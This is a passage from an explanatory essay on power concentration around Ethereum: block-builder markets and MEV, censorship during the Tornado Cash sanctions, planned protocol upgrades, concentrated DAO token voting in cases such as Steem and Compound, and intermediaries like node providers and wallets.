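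Lido has done better than the network as a whole. No program of this type ran more than 33 percent of Lido's validators. Geth, once the dominant program for the separate job of executing transactions, had fallen to 37 percent among Lido's professional operators, half its 2021 share. Lido's contributors had spent years pressing operators to switch, and since early 2024 the operators have published their commitments. As with Google's upgrade to email encryption, a large organization can spread a defense quickly because it has few people to persuade.

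Cloud hosting is another shared dependency. Nearly 48 percent of the professional operators' validators ran on public clouds, and roughly one in six ran on Amazon Web Services. Lido reports that none of Amazon's major outages that quarter disrupted its service.

### How the order of transactions earns money

Whoever assembles a block decides the order of its transactions, and the order can be worth money. For example, suppose an exchange that runs as software on Ethereum holds 1,000 ETH and 1,000,000 units of a token, and sets prices by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. Ignoring fees, a customer who pays 50 ETH receives 47,619 tokens.

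Suppose a trader sees the pending order and arranges to buy first, also with 50 ETH. The trader gets the 47,619 tokens, the price rises, and the customer receives only 43,290. The trader then sells in the same block for 54.75 ETH, making a profit of 4.75 ETH. This is called a sandwich attack. Other strategies exploit price differences between exchanges, which can benefit ordinary users by bringing prices into line. The total that someone can earn by choosing, ordering and leaving out transactions is called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

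MEV gave large stakers an advantage that the rest of Ethereum's design had avoided. Finding MEV opportunities takes fast computers, trading skill and capital. If every validator had to find them alone, professionals would earn more from each block than people with one machine at home, and stake would move to the professionals.

Ethereum's developers responded by separating the two jobs, an arrangement called proposer-builder separation. Traders known as searchers look for profitable sequences of transactions and send them to builders, along with a payment for including them. A builder combines these sequences with ordinary transactions into a complete block and bids to have it published. The validator whose turn it is to propose takes the highest bid. A home staker can therefore collect about as much per block as an exchange without knowing anything about trading.

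Both sides of the sale need protection. A validator who saw the block before committing could copy the profitable trades, and a builder who got paid first could fail to deliver. Intermediaries called relays hold the block, check the bid and show the validator only a summary. Once the validator signs it, the relay publishes the rest. The software that connects validators to relays, MEV-Boost, comes from a company called Flashbots and is not part of Ethereum's rules, so both sides have to trust the relay. Dishonest validators have exploited faults in relays to steal searchers' trades.

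### From many builders to two

The separation protected small stakers, but block building quickly became concentrated. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that no builder had more than 20 percent of the market in late 2022. *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (Öz, Sui and colleagues, 2024) found that three builders (Beaverbuild, rsync and Titan) produced about 80 percent of the blocks sold through MEV-Boost between October 2023 and March 2024. By September 2024, Titan and Beaverbuild alone had 87.7 percent. Shares that large give an HHI of at least 3,800, more than twice the level at which US antitrust officials call a market highly concentrated.

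By December 2025, validators were buying more than 92.5 percent of all blocks this way. Beaverbuild's share had passed to BuilderNet, a system that several organizations run together on hardware designed to hide transactions from its operators. Zhang and colleagues consider the market as concentrated as before. If BuilderNet's operators cannot see or alter the transactions they handle, each of them has less power than Beaverbuild had, but users then have to trust the hardware and the people who write BuilderNet's code.

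Exclusive deals explain much of the concentration among builders. A builder who sees only public transactions has no advantage over rivals and must bid away nearly all of the profit. A searcher who sends a valuable trade to only one builder lets that builder bid with revenue its rivals don't have. Searchers prefer builders who win often, because a trade earns nothing if it is left out of the block. Öz and colleagues examined nearly 1.2 million blocks and described this as a "chicken-and-egg" problem, in which builders need exclusive transactions to make money but receive them only after they have become large. Some builders, including Beaverbuild and rsync, avoided the problem by doing their own trading.

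A builder with half the market will receive about half of everything without any special deal, so a large share of a stream of transactions does not by itself show exclusivity. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared each stream with the market as a whole, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, D = Σ p_b log₂(p_b / q_b), where p_b is the fraction of the stream's payments that goes to builder b and q_b is that builder's share of the market. A stream that divides its payments exactly as the market does scores 0. One that pays only a builder with half the market scores 1, and one that pays only a builder with a fifth of the market scores about 2.3. They also gave more weight to streams that paid more, so that a few chance transactions would not count as a deal.

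Zhang and colleagues applied this to 164,249 streams from September 2023 to August 2025 and classified 75 as exclusive. Those 75 supplied about 71 percent of builders' trading revenue. Small builders either depended entirely on exclusive streams or had none, while the leaders had more varied income. At first, the leaders' market shares rose and fell with their exclusive revenue, but that link later disappeared. Zhang and colleagues infer that exclusive deals helped the leaders get ahead and that their size now sustains itself.

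The researchers go further and call concentration an inevitable result of separating builders from proposers, because building has economies of scale, unequal information and high barriers to entry. Two years of data from one market cannot establish inevitability, and their detailed data omits the new system's first year, when the early leaders emerged. Still, the market became more concentrated, as they would predict, while everyone involved could see it happening. The arrival of BuilderNet changed which builders led the market more than it changed the leaders' market shares.

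Defenders of the arrangement reply that an auction needs only a few serious bidders. If one builder can earn 0.10 ETH from a block and another 0.09, the first has to bid slightly above 0.09, and the validator receives about 90 percent of the value. Ten more bidders would hardly change the price. This argument is weaker when a builder has exclusive access to some trades. If the first builder also has private trades worth 0.05 ETH, it can still win with a bid just above 0.09 and keep about 0.06. The validator's share then falls to about 60 percent, even though the number of bidders is the same. Among the ten largest builders, Öz and colleagues found that those with larger market shares also kept larger profit margins, as one would expect if competition only partly restrains the leaders.

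In his 2021 essay *Endgame*, Buterin argued that block production would probably concentrate under any likely design, and that this would be acceptable if ordinary users could check every block and builders could not censor transactions. By that standard, a builder's market share matters less than whether the builder can keep transactions out of the ledger.

### The Tornado Cash test

In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that mixes many users' funds to hide where each payment came from. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money, and other people had used it for privacy. No company ran the core software, so nobody could switch it off. But the sanctions made American firms afraid to process its transactions, and several relays and builders began to leave them out.

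On the peak day, in November 2022, about 79 percent of Ethereum's blocks came through relays that said they followed the sanctions. Most of these blocks excluded nothing, because few people were trying to use Tornado Cash at any given moment. Over a longer period, *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter et al., 2023) traced 46 percent of blocks to builders or relays that filtered, and found that the average wait for an affected transaction rose by 85 percent, from about 16 seconds to 29.

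As on Bitcoin, leaving out a transaction only delays it until someone willing to include it adds a block. On Ethereum, a new validator gets a turn every 12 seconds. If 79 percent of blocks exclude the transaction and turns are independent, the average wait is 12 / (1 − 0.79), or about 57 seconds. Fewer than one transaction in 100,000 would wait more than ten minutes. No majority of validators is known to have tried to block such transactions permanently.

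Filtering also declined before the law changed, as new relays opened without filters and many validators switched to them. The filtered share of blocks fell below half by February 2023. A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority over the program's unchangeable code, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The government had more success against Roman Storm, one of the developers, whom a New York jury convicted in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business.

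This is some of the best evidence for the power claim. A powerful government discouraged most of a network's suppliers from handling certain payments, and the payments went through within a minute or so. But that result depended on the minority who refused to filter. A validator can decline to filter by changing a setting. It can also build its own blocks and give up little income, since tips and MEV made up less than 4 percent of staking income in the third quarter of 2026, by The Block's figures. If the few remaining builders all filtered, every validator who kept buying blocks from them would filter too.

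Some relays may still filter transactions. Zelcore, which sells a cryptocurrency wallet, wrote that in April 2026 three of the seven major relays enforced US sanctions and five relays delivered about 94 percent of the blocks sold through MEV-Boost. The page is weak evidence because it also lists Beaverbuild and rsync as leading builders, which matches the figures from two years earlier.

### What Glamsterdam would change

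Ethereum's next major upgrade, Glamsterdam, would make proposer-builder separation part of the network's rules. As of late November 2026, it was not yet live on the main network.

Accounts of Glamsterdam's status conflict because its schedule kept slipping. The Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #9* (April 2026) said that building the separation into the protocol was proving harder than expected. The upgrade went live on the Sepolia test network on October 6, and developers planned to activate it on a second test network, Hoodi, on October 26. On October 22 they postponed that activation, according to the Foundation's *Protocol Announcements*. A November 6 post in the Foundation's *Research & Development* attributes the delay to a security firm's finding that some applications would become vulnerable when the upgrade changed the fees for computation and storage.

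On November 26 the developers scheduled the Glamsterdam upgrade for December 15 on the Hoodi testnet but set no date for the main network, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). The main network's activation date was also blank in the upgrade's official specification, *EIP-7773* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2024).

*Glamsterdam*, a guide on Ethereum's public website, explains the new procedure. A builder would commit to a block and a payment under rules that every validator enforces, so neither side would need a relay to guarantee the exchange. A committee of validators would check whether the builder delivered the block on time. Blocks would also have about 9 seconds to spread across the network instead of about 2, which would allow larger blocks. The same upgrade would let stake leave about four times as fast, so the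 minimum time for a complete exit from Lido would fall from about five months to about five weeks.

Glamsterdam would therefore remove the need to trust relays, although according to the guide, some builders and validators may keep using them for extra features. The upgrade would do little about concentration among builders, because searchers could still give their best trades to one firm, which could then outbid the rest and leave out transactions it disliked.

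A separate proposal, fork-choice enforced inclusion lists (FOCIL), addresses the last problem. A small group of randomly chosen validators would publish lists of waiting transactions, and other validators would reject a block that omitted those transactions without a good reason, such as lack of space. Builders would lose the ability to exclude a payment even if they stayed as large as they are now. The proposal follows Buterin's 2021 essay in accepting concentration in one layer and trying to remove the power that comes with it.

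FOCIL is the main feature planned for Hegotá, the upgrade after Glamsterdam, but its place is uncertain. The Block reports that developers debated at their November 26 meeting whether to scale it back and put the effort into protecting Ethereum from quantum computers and AI-assisted code breaking. Caspar Schwarz-Schilling, a cofounder of the research group Ethlabs, argued for dropping it. The developers postponed the decision.

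## Who holds the tokens, and who decides in token-governed projects?

Ethereum's developers decide by discussion what goes into an upgrade, and owners of ether have no formal vote on it. Many projects that run on Ethereum, including Lido, instead let the owners of a token vote on rules and spending, so anyone who buys enough of the token can control the project. Whether power stays decentralized in these projects depends on how widely people hold the tokens and how many of them vote.

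### Who owns the coins

The economists Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar estimated that 10,000 individual investors owned about 5 million bitcoins at the end of 2020, more than a quarter of the supply. Exchanges and other intermediaries held another 5.5 million, mostly for customers. Estimates like these require guesses about who controls which address. For example, an exchange may keep a million customers' coins at one address, which makes ownership look more concentrated than it is.

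Investment funds and listed companies have since become some of the largest holders. At the end of 2025, US funds that buy bitcoin for their investors held about 1.3 million coins, or 6.5 percent of the supply. Strategy, a software company that sells shares and debt to buy bitcoin, had about 672,000, or 3.4 percent. By late September 2026, Bitmine had staked about 4 percent of all ether. Thousands of investors share in the gains and losses, but a few managers decide what to do with the coins.

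This concentration gives large holders only limited power over Bitcoin and Ethereum. Owning bitcoin gives no vote on Bitcoin's rules, and ether holders influence new blocks only if they stake their ether. Large holders can move the price, and if a dispute splits the currency, as happened to Bitcoin in 2017, they can sell the version they dislike. In a DAO, however, tokens serve as votes on the project's decisions.

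Founders and investors often start with a large share of a project's voting tokens. Bitcoin's creator reserved no coins for insiders in 2009, though he mined many of the early ones. Ethereum's founders set aside 12 million of the first 72 million ether, about 17 percent, for early contributors and the Ethereum Foundation. In 2020 Uniswap allotted 40 percent of its UNI tokens to its team, investors and advisers. In *Balance of power*, Buterin charts insiders' share of new tokens from 2009 to 2021 as an example of profit-seekers taking over an industry that enthusiasts started.

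Giving insiders no tokens doesn't solve the problem, because only people who hear about a launch in time can take part. Buterin's 2021 essay *Moving beyond coin voting governance* questions whether even Bitcoin's launch was fair, since miners had collected a quarter of all the coins by the end of 2010, when few people knew about it. Yearn, an investment service on Ethereum, reserved no tokens for its founder or investors in 2020, but people who held other projects' tokens soon owned a large share of Yearn's. The MIT group also found that ownership of voting tokens ended up similarly concentrated regardless of who received them first.

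### How a small holder can decide a vote

In a typical DAO, a holder with enough tokens publishes a proposal, often as code that will run if the proposal passes. Other holders vote for a few days. The proposal passes if more tokens support it than oppose it and if support reaches a minimum called a quorum. Many DAOs then wait a day or more before running the code, to give people who object time to react. To avoid transaction fees, some DAOs hold votes on Snapshot, a website outside the blockchain, but then somebody has to carry out the result.

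Holders can also delegate their votes to another person while keeping the tokens. The delegate votes for them until they choose someone else. Delegation is meant to help people who don't have time to study every proposal.

Winning a vote takes just over half of the tokens cast, so low turnout greatly reduces the number needed. At 10 percent turnout, a holder with just over 5 percent of all tokens decides the result even if every other voter objects. A quorum of 4 percent would not stop that holder, whose own tokens are enough to meet it.

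A holder can also tip a divided vote with much less. If holders of 4 percent of the supply vote for a proposal and holders of 5 percent vote against it, anyone else with slightly more than 1 percent can pass it.

Turnout this low is common. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which holders voted with fewer than 10 percent of tokens in an average vote at Uniswap and at Compound, a lending service on Ethereum. Another study in the review puts average participation in DAOs at 6.3 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent at ordinary corporations. Many small corporate shareholders don't vote either, but large investment funds vote on behalf of their clients, whereas most exchanges don't vote with the tokens they hold for customers.

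### What the voting studies found

In an early study of token ownership, Nadler and Schär (2020) found that 5 to 10 addresses often held more than half of a token's supply. Later researchers also counted votes. At Compound, an average of three voters cast a majority of the votes. In a study of 342 DAOs, Cong and his coauthors found that voters with more than 5 percent of the votes on a proposal together controlled 76.2 percent of the voting power.

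Large holders may also have different aims from other voters. The same researchers found that people who managed proposals traded on what they knew and beat the market by 9.5 percent, while other voters made no significant short-term gain. A separate study of 872 DAOs found that in 7.54 percent, project developers, administrators and other insiders held enough votes on average to decide the outcome alone. In the rest, insiders needed support from others, though perhaps not much.

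These studies treat each DAO separately, but an investor can hold tokens in several. *Concentration in Governance Control Across Decentralised Finance Protocols* (Eisermann, Campajola and colleagues, 2025) uses monthly records of the addresses holding each of 15 voting tokens between January 2021 and June 2022. For each pair of tokens, it tests whether more addresses held both than chance would predict. If 1,000 of 10,000 addresses hold one token and 500 hold another, about 50 should hold both by chance (1,000 × 500 / 10,000), and a much larger number suggests a real connection.

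The researchers found 35 such pairs, each connected by at most about 300 addresses. In some pairs, the shared holders had an average of up to 34 percent of the two tokens' supply. Institutions accounted for most of the shared holdings in most pairs. An investor with a large stake in two competing lending services might vote for a rule at one because it helps the other. However, the researchers measured holdings, not votes, and their data ends in mid-2022. Some of the connections also involve software that holds tokens for many users.

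Newer data shows that votes are still concentrated. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) examined five DAOs up to June 2025. At Compound, 19 addresses held more than half of all tokens. Thirteen delegates controlled more than half of the delegated votes there, as did 16 delegates at Uniswap.

Whether Nouns or Compound looks more concentrated again depends on the statistic. Nouns, a DAO whose tokens are digital artworks, has a Gini coefficient of 0.75 for ownership, while Compound's is above 0.99, partly because Compound has many holders with tiny balances. But nine holders own half of Nouns' tokens, compared with 19 for Compound.

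Self-delegation makes support for Uniswap's delegates look far more evenly spread than it is. Uniswap requires holders to delegate to themselves before they can vote, and these self-delegations make up about 92 percent of the total. With them included, the Gini for the number of supporters per delegate is only 0.08. When Messias and Ide counted only delegates with more than one supporter, it rose to 0.71. They partly blame Tally, a website where many DAO members choose delegates. By default, Tally lists the delegates with the most votes first, so newcomers who pick from the top add to the largest delegates' lead.

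They report that a single delegate controls more than half of the delegated votes at ENS, a service that gives Ethereum addresses readable names. This result probably needs a different explanation. The ENS treasury's own tokens may account for part of that share, since other researchers found that those tokens could be used to vote when they should not have been.

*Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) finds that how voters divide their voting power is linked to an option's position on the ballot and to the choice made by the proposal's author. The ballot's layout may therefore affect how people vote, and a proposal's author may have influence beyond the votes their tokens give them.

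### How safeguards concentrate votes

In the largest recent comparison, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined the code and token records, as of September 1, 2025, of 48 active public DAOs with large treasuries. In 39 of them, the top ten holders had more than half of the voting power. They attribute part of the concentration to rules that DAOs adopted for good reasons.

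Thirty-six of the 48 DAOs require holders to register their address before voting. Registration lets a DAO exclude tokens that shouldn't be used to vote, such as those in its treasury or those promised to employees who haven't yet earned them. But on average only 21 percent of eligible tokens were registered. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, exchanges and trading or lending programs held more tokens than voters had registered.

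Many people who keep tokens on an exchange have no vote, but letting the exchange vote for them could be worse. In 2022 Binance registered to vote at Uniswap with tokens it held for customers. After public protest, it withdrew and called the registration a mistake. Binance is also the largest holder of Lido's governance token, and Lido doesn't require holders to register before voting. According to Pahari and colleagues, Binance could decide Lido's votes alone, though Lido's stakers can now delay some decisions.

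Another safeguard requires voters to lock up their tokens, so that an attacker can't buy tokens, vote for a harmful proposal and sell before the price falls. A study of 28 attacks on DAOs found that 10 relied on buying votes on the open market. In the 2026 sample, none of the DAOs that lock voters' tokens had suffered such an attack.

Some locks last for years, though, and many holders pay an intermediary to avoid them. The intermediary locks the tokens, keeps the votes, and gives the holder a tradable substitute that still earns a share of the DAO's profits.

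| DAO | Longest lock | Intermediary | Its share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancer | 1 year | Aura | 65% |
| Angle | 4 years | StakeDAO | 57% |
| Curve | 4 years | Convex | 53% |
| Frax | 4 years | Convex | 46% |

This resembles liquid staking on Ethereum. The rule that keeps out short-term buyers has moved about half of the votes in each of these four DAOs to one organization. That organization may itself be a DAO, so people who want to influence Curve, for example, can buy votes at Convex instead.

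Delegation had a smaller and less consistent effect. In about a fifth of the DAOs, the top ten delegates' share of the votes exceeded the top ten direct holders' share by more than five percentage points. At Gitcoin, a DAO that funds open-source software, the gap was 19.5 points. In about 40 percent of the DAOs that allow delegation, the difference was negligible. Delegation spread votes out only at 0x, a trading project that was also the only DAO in the sample to let holders divide their votes among several delegates.

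### Steem and the exchanges

Exchanges did vote on Steem, a blockchain that supported a blogging site called Steemit. Its users elected 20 "witnesses" to add most of its blocks. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) explains that votes were weighted by the stake behind them and that users could let a proxy vote for them. Each account could support up to 30 witnesses at full weight, so a group with more stake than everyone else combined could elect all 20.

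In February 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the Tron blockchain, bought the company behind Steemit along with its large reserve of STEEM tokens. Users said the company had always promised to spend this reserve on attracting and supporting the community. On February 24 the witnesses, a small elected group, changed the software so that the reserve could not vote. Sun's side called this an illegal seizure of property. They had a point, since the witnesses had disabled the voting rights of an owner they distrusted.

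On March 2 Sun's side won control with the help of the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, which locked up more than 42 million STEEM, much of it their customers' deposits, and supported his candidates. According to The Block's *Tron takeover?*, all 20 elected witnesses lost their places. Steem normally took 13 weeks to release locked tokens, so the exchanges had also risked leaving their customers unable to withdraw. Sun's team promised an emergency change that would cut the wait to a few days.

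Changpeng Zhao, who ran Binance, said he had approved what he took to be a routine upgrade and received no payment for it. The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reported that Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes within a day or so. Buterin called the episode an apparent "de facto bribe attack". Customers had deposited their tokens with exchanges for convenience, which also gave the exchanges voting power that nobody had meant to sell.

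Many of Steem's users and developers then left and, on March 20, started Hive, a fork that copied Steem's accounts, posts and balances but gave no tokens to Sun's reserve. Exchanges that had helped Sun, including Binance and Huobi, supported the fork, according to CoinDesk (2020). Hive requires people to wait 30 days after locking tokens before they can vote, which ForkLog describes as a defense against another sudden takeover. Two months after the fork, Steem's new witnesses approved software that took about 23.6 million STEEM from 64 accounts, many belonging to people who had opposed Sun.

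Steem is evidence against the power claim, because one buyer and three companies replaced its whole elected leadership in a day. Hive is evidence for a weaker version, because the community lost control of the old system but could take its records elsewhere. Users of a company's blogging site normally can't do that.

### Compound's close vote

Compound faced a crisis in 2024 after a trader known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys bought COMP, its voting token. They asked the DAO to put 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, into a vault they had designed. They described this as an investment that would earn income for the DAO. Opponents saw it as an attempt to take the tokens and their voting power.

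The proposal, the group's third attempt that year, passed on July 28 by 682,191 votes to 633,636. About 13 percent of COMP's total supply of 10 million tokens was used to vote, and less than 7 percent was enough to win. The margin was less than 0.5 percent of the supply. Most COMP holders could not have joined the vote at the last minute, because Compound counts only votes registered before voting begins. Even in September 2025, only about 19 percent of the supply had been registered.

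The code did not run immediately, and the two sides negotiated during the delay. The group withdrew the proposal in exchange for a plan to pay 30 percent of Compound's reserves each year to people who staked COMP. That figure seems to belong to the settlement, although Balietti and colleagues give it as the share of reserves the proposal would have sent to the vault.

A built-in delay and a private bargain let Compound keep the $24 million, a better outcome than the vote alone would have produced. But most token holders took no part, and the group gained something by threatening the DAO, which gives other investors a reason to try the same.

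### What Aave's voters did not control

A DAO can hold orderly votes and still lack control over much of what its users depend on. The DAO of Aave, another lending service on Ethereum, governs the service's software and treasury, but a company called Aave Labs builds the website that many people use to access it. In December 2025 a delegate noticed that fees from a new trading feature on the website, which he estimated at about $10 million a year, were going to the company instead of the DAO.

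Another developer, Ernesto Boado, proposed that the DAO take ownership of Aave's name, web addresses and social media accounts. Aave Labs put the proposal to a vote just before Christmas, and Boado objected that he had not agreed to the timing. About 55 percent of the votes opposed the proposal, 41 percent were abstentions and less than 4 percent were in favor. Many of the abstentions may have been protests against the rushed process, so the result isn't a clear measure of what holders wanted.

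In February 2026 Aave Labs offered to give the DAO all revenue from its products in return for funding. Public pressure had changed the company's position even though the vote had failed. But the company had been able to redirect the fees because it controlled the website. The tokens gave voters power over the lending software, but they had to bargain with the company over anything else.

### The case for concentrated votes

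Defenders of token voting point out that few people want to study interest rates or software changes every week. Voters in democracies elect representatives, and shareholders appoint directors. Even if 13 delegates control most of Compound's delegated votes, holders can compare their records and switch to another at any time, which citizens usually can't do between elections. Some evidence suggests that influential voters in DAOs usually vote the same way as the rest of the community, but this means less than it might because many proposals are routine and receive almost no opposition.

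Large holders also have money at stake. If a bad decision halves a token's price, someone who owns 7 percent of the supply loses far more than someone with a few dollars' worth. This gives large holders a reason to be careful when all holders gain or lose together, but it protects other holders much less when a proposal benefits its supporters at everyone else's expense.

Suppose the winning voters in Compound's vote owned all 682,191 tokens they voted with, and that critics were right that they would have ended up with another 499,000. They would then have held about 1.18 million tokens, so COMP's price would have had to fall by more than 42 percent before they lost money overall.

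Bribery exploits the same gap between private and shared losses. *Votes as buy orders*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, gives an example with 1,000 voters. An attacker offers each voter 5 points to support a harmful decision. Each voter expects to lose only 1 point by accepting, since one vote makes little difference, so they all accept. The attacker pays 5,000 points and gains 20,000, while the voters together lose 100,000. An exchange could pay such a bribe without mentioning votes, by offering high interest on deposits of the token and then voting with the deposited tokens.

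Defenders also argue that the threat of a fork restrains large holders, as it eventually did at Steem. The Defiant reports that Buterin suggested strengthening this threat. When a community forks after a very bad decision, the new version would destroy the tokens of everyone who voted for that decision, so a bribed voter would risk their whole holding. But this would give whoever designs the fork a great deal of power, and could frighten honest people out of voting on anything controversial.

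The threat is weaker for DAOs that hold other assets. Hive's founders could copy posts and balances because these were entries on Steem's own ledger. Anyone can copy Compound's code, but the copy starts empty because the ether and other coins people have deposited stay in the original. Each depositor has to move their own coins, and the treasury stays under the control of the people who won the vote.

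### Other ways to count votes

Buterin has long argued for moving beyond one vote per token. FXStreet's *Vitalik thinks token based decentralized governance is holding DeFi back* (2021) lists suggestions of his, including one vote per verified person, votes for people who have done useful work for a project, and quadratic voting. In one version of quadratic voting, a holder's votes equal the square root of their tokens. A holder of 1 million tokens gets 1,000 votes, while 1,000 people with 100 tokens each get 10,000 votes in total, even though together they hold only a tenth as many tokens.

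The rule stops working if the large holder can pretend to be many people. Dividing T tokens equally among n accounts gives n × √(T/n) = √(nT) votes, which is √n times as many as before. With 100 accounts, the holder of 1 million tokens gets 10,000 votes, as many as all 1,000 small holders combined. One vote per token doesn't have this weakness, because splitting tokens among accounts doesn't change the total number of votes.

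Quadratic voting has worked where everyone already knew who the voters were. In 2019, Democratic members of Colorado's House of Representatives used it to rank bills that needed funding. Each member had 100 tokens, and casting n votes for a bill required n² tokens. The results gave party leaders a clear ranking, with an equal pay bill at the top. Members could not create fake voters, but they also had little reason to cheat because the ballot was only advisory.

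DAOs that check identities have had mixed results. Goldfinch, a lending project, lets anyone own its token but requires an identity check before voting, and holders of only 0.43 percent of its tokens have registered. Nexus Mutual, which offers a form of insurance, requires the check before anyone can own its token, and holders of about 72 percent have registered. The comparison suggests that holders will prove who they are to get an investment but rarely do so just to vote. Identity checks also require a central party, which can exclude people. Even with these checks, votes remain unequal if the DAO still counts them by token.

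Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, went further by adding a second chamber with one vote per member alongside its token holders. In early 2024, about 145 members divided 30 million OP tokens among 501 projects they judged useful. Members could not buy extra votes, but Optimism's foundation and existing members had chosen most of the voters, so part of the influence that wealthy token holders lost went to whoever controlled admission.

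Two projects in the 2026 sample, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, each elect a seven-person council for six-month terms. Each member has one vote on the council, regardless of how many votes they won. Tokens still determine who wins a seat, and holders can't withdraw their support before the next election. Seven named people are easier to hold responsible than many anonymous accounts, but also easier to pressure or bribe.

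Secret ballots could make bribery harder. DAO votes are usually public, so someone who buys a vote can check that the voter voted as agreed. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that in early 2026 Buterin recommended anonymous votes using MACI, a system that prevents voters from proving how they voted. He also rejected tokens as a way to measure what a community wants, because anyone can buy 51 percent of them. MACI still relies on a coordinator who can see the votes but cannot change the count without being caught. MACI would not have helped Steem, where the exchanges held the tokens and cast the votes themselves.

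## Which companies stand between users and blockchains?

Aave's voters governed a lending service but not the website that many people used to reach it. Most blockchain users similarly depend on several companies for access. These companies decide what users see and whether a payment reaches the network, but counts of miners, validators and votes omit them.

### The companies behind one payment

Suppose Ana wants to send her brother $100 through Ethereum. She opens an account at an exchange, proves her identity and buys 100 stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to redeem for a dollar each. She downloads a wallet, a program that holds her private key (the secret number used to sign her payments). The exchange then sends the tokens to her wallet.

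To pay her brother, she visits a payment website, which prepares a transaction for her to approve in her wallet. The wallet signs the transaction and sends it to a node provider, a company that keeps full copies of the ledger and handles requests from apps that don't keep their own. The provider, which may rent its computers from a cloud company, passes the transaction to the network, and a builder puts it in a block.

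| Company | What it can see | What it can block or change | What an expert can do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Ana's identity, balance and trades | Her account, her withdrawals and the entries in its own books | Keep tokens in a wallet |
| App store | That she downloaded the wallet | New installations and updates | Install the program from its developer, if the device allows it |
| Wallet developer | Her addresses and, if dishonest, her key | What she sees and signs | Use an open-source wallet and check its code |
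| Website | Her address and the payment she prepares | Her access, and the transaction it asks her to approve | Write the transaction without the website |
| Node provider | Her internet address, the balances she looks up and the payments she sends | Her requests and the answers she gets | Run a full copy of the ledger |
| Cloud company | Which firms rent its machines | Every service on those machines | Use a computer at home |
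| Stablecoin issuer | All transfers on the public ledger, and who redeems tokens | Redemption, and transfers if the token's code lets it freeze them | Pay in ether, which has no issuer but an unstable price |

Most of these companies can delay Ana's payment but cannot reverse it once its block is final. An exchange can reverse a transfer between two of its own customers, because that transfer is not recorded on the blockchain. A dishonest wallet developer could do the most damage, since the wallet holds Ana's key and could send her tokens to anyone.

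Using a blockchain without going through a company takes effort. According to Wang and Van Cutsem (2025), in *Depermissioning Web3*, a full copy of Ethereum needs 2 terabytes of solid-state storage and a connection of 25 megabits per second. A hobbyist's desktop computer can meet those requirements, but a phone cannot.

People who want lower fees often pay through a network built on top of Ethereum, which puts another company between them and the blockchain. One firm usually runs the network's sequencer, the computer that puts transactions in order. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) lists sequencer outages at Arbitrum, Optimism, Starknet and zkSync Era. It also lists outages in 2023 and 2025 at Base, Coinbase's network.

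### The token that vanished from its owner's wallet

In *My first impressions of web3*, Moxie Marlinspike (2022), the founder of the encrypted messenger Signal, describes building two small apps and an NFT to test how decentralized web3 was. He explains that most NFTs contain only a web address for their picture, without a fingerprint to show which picture belongs there, so whoever runs the web server can change the picture after the sale. His own server sent one image to the marketplace OpenSea, another to its rival Rarible, and a pile-of-poo emoji to the buyer's wallet. A fingerprint of the kind IPFS uses would have exposed the switch.

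A few days later OpenSea removed the NFT without explanation. The NFT then disappeared from every wallet on his device, although the ledger still recorded it. The wallets got their list of his NFTs from OpenSea instead of the ledger. MetaMask, a widely used wallet, got balances from the node provider Infura, recent transactions from Etherscan, and NFTs from OpenSea. None of the three companies signed its responses, so a user could not prove afterward that one had lied.

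Marlinspike thinks this happens because people, and even software companies, do not want to run their own servers. Firms that run servers for others can then add features faster than independent groups can agree on a standard. For example, the NFT standard he used did not cover royalties for artists, so OpenSea set up its own system. Defenders of blockchains reply that users can leave a bad company because the ledger is public. Marlinspike considers this too simple, since a new marketplace gives its owner little control if people's wallets still show only what OpenSea shows. He compares this to running a private mail server when most of the people you email use Gmail.

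OpenSea was easier to challenge than he expected. Blur opened a few months after his essay and soon took much of OpenSea's business. Some people do run servers, as the email figures show. Thousands of computers hold copies of Ethereum, but they don't help a person whose wallet never contacts them.

### What node providers can do

Node providers are harder to avoid than a marketplace, because an app that doesn't keep its own copy of the ledger has to query someone else's. Wang and Van Cutsem estimated the providers' shares from another team's records of web traffic at 1,572 apps, of which 383 contacted providers directly. Infura served 47.5 percent of the 383, Alchemy 31.1 percent, Binance 12.0 percent, Ankr 9.4 percent and Cloudflare 6.8 percent. Some apps used more than one provider.

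At least 82 of the 383 apps in this sample, or 21 percent, used neither Infura nor Alchemy, whereas Marlinspike had written that almost all apps used one or the other. But the sample counts small and popular apps equally, and it leaves out apps that reach the blockchain only through the user's wallet. The MetaMask wallet uses Infura by default, so Infura's share of users could be larger than its share of apps.

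A provider can give false answers, though it can't forge Ana's signature. *Software Supply Chain Security of Web3* (2025) warns that an attacker who took over a popular provider could show false balances and payment histories in thousands of apps at once. A merchant might then ship goods for a payment that never arrived. *The Merkle Mountain Belt* (2025) adds that false information may lead users to sign payments they would otherwise have avoided. Providers also see which accounts a person looks up, which the ledger doesn't record. The law may require them to refuse users in some countries.

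Users can escape some of this power by switching providers. Many wallets allow this, though most people keep the default. An app's users often can't switch, because the developer picks the provider.

Ethereum's rules do little to create alternatives, because they offer no reward for answering users' requests and no penalty for lying to them. Wang and Van Cutsem propose a system in which the operator of a full copy of the blockchain puts down a deposit. Users set money aside and sign over a tiny payment with each request. If an answer fails a cryptographic check, the user can submit proof and the operator loses part of the deposit. Their prototype works with Geth, but we can't tell from a prototype whether operators would earn enough to compete with Infura.

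### Buterin's reply and what has changed

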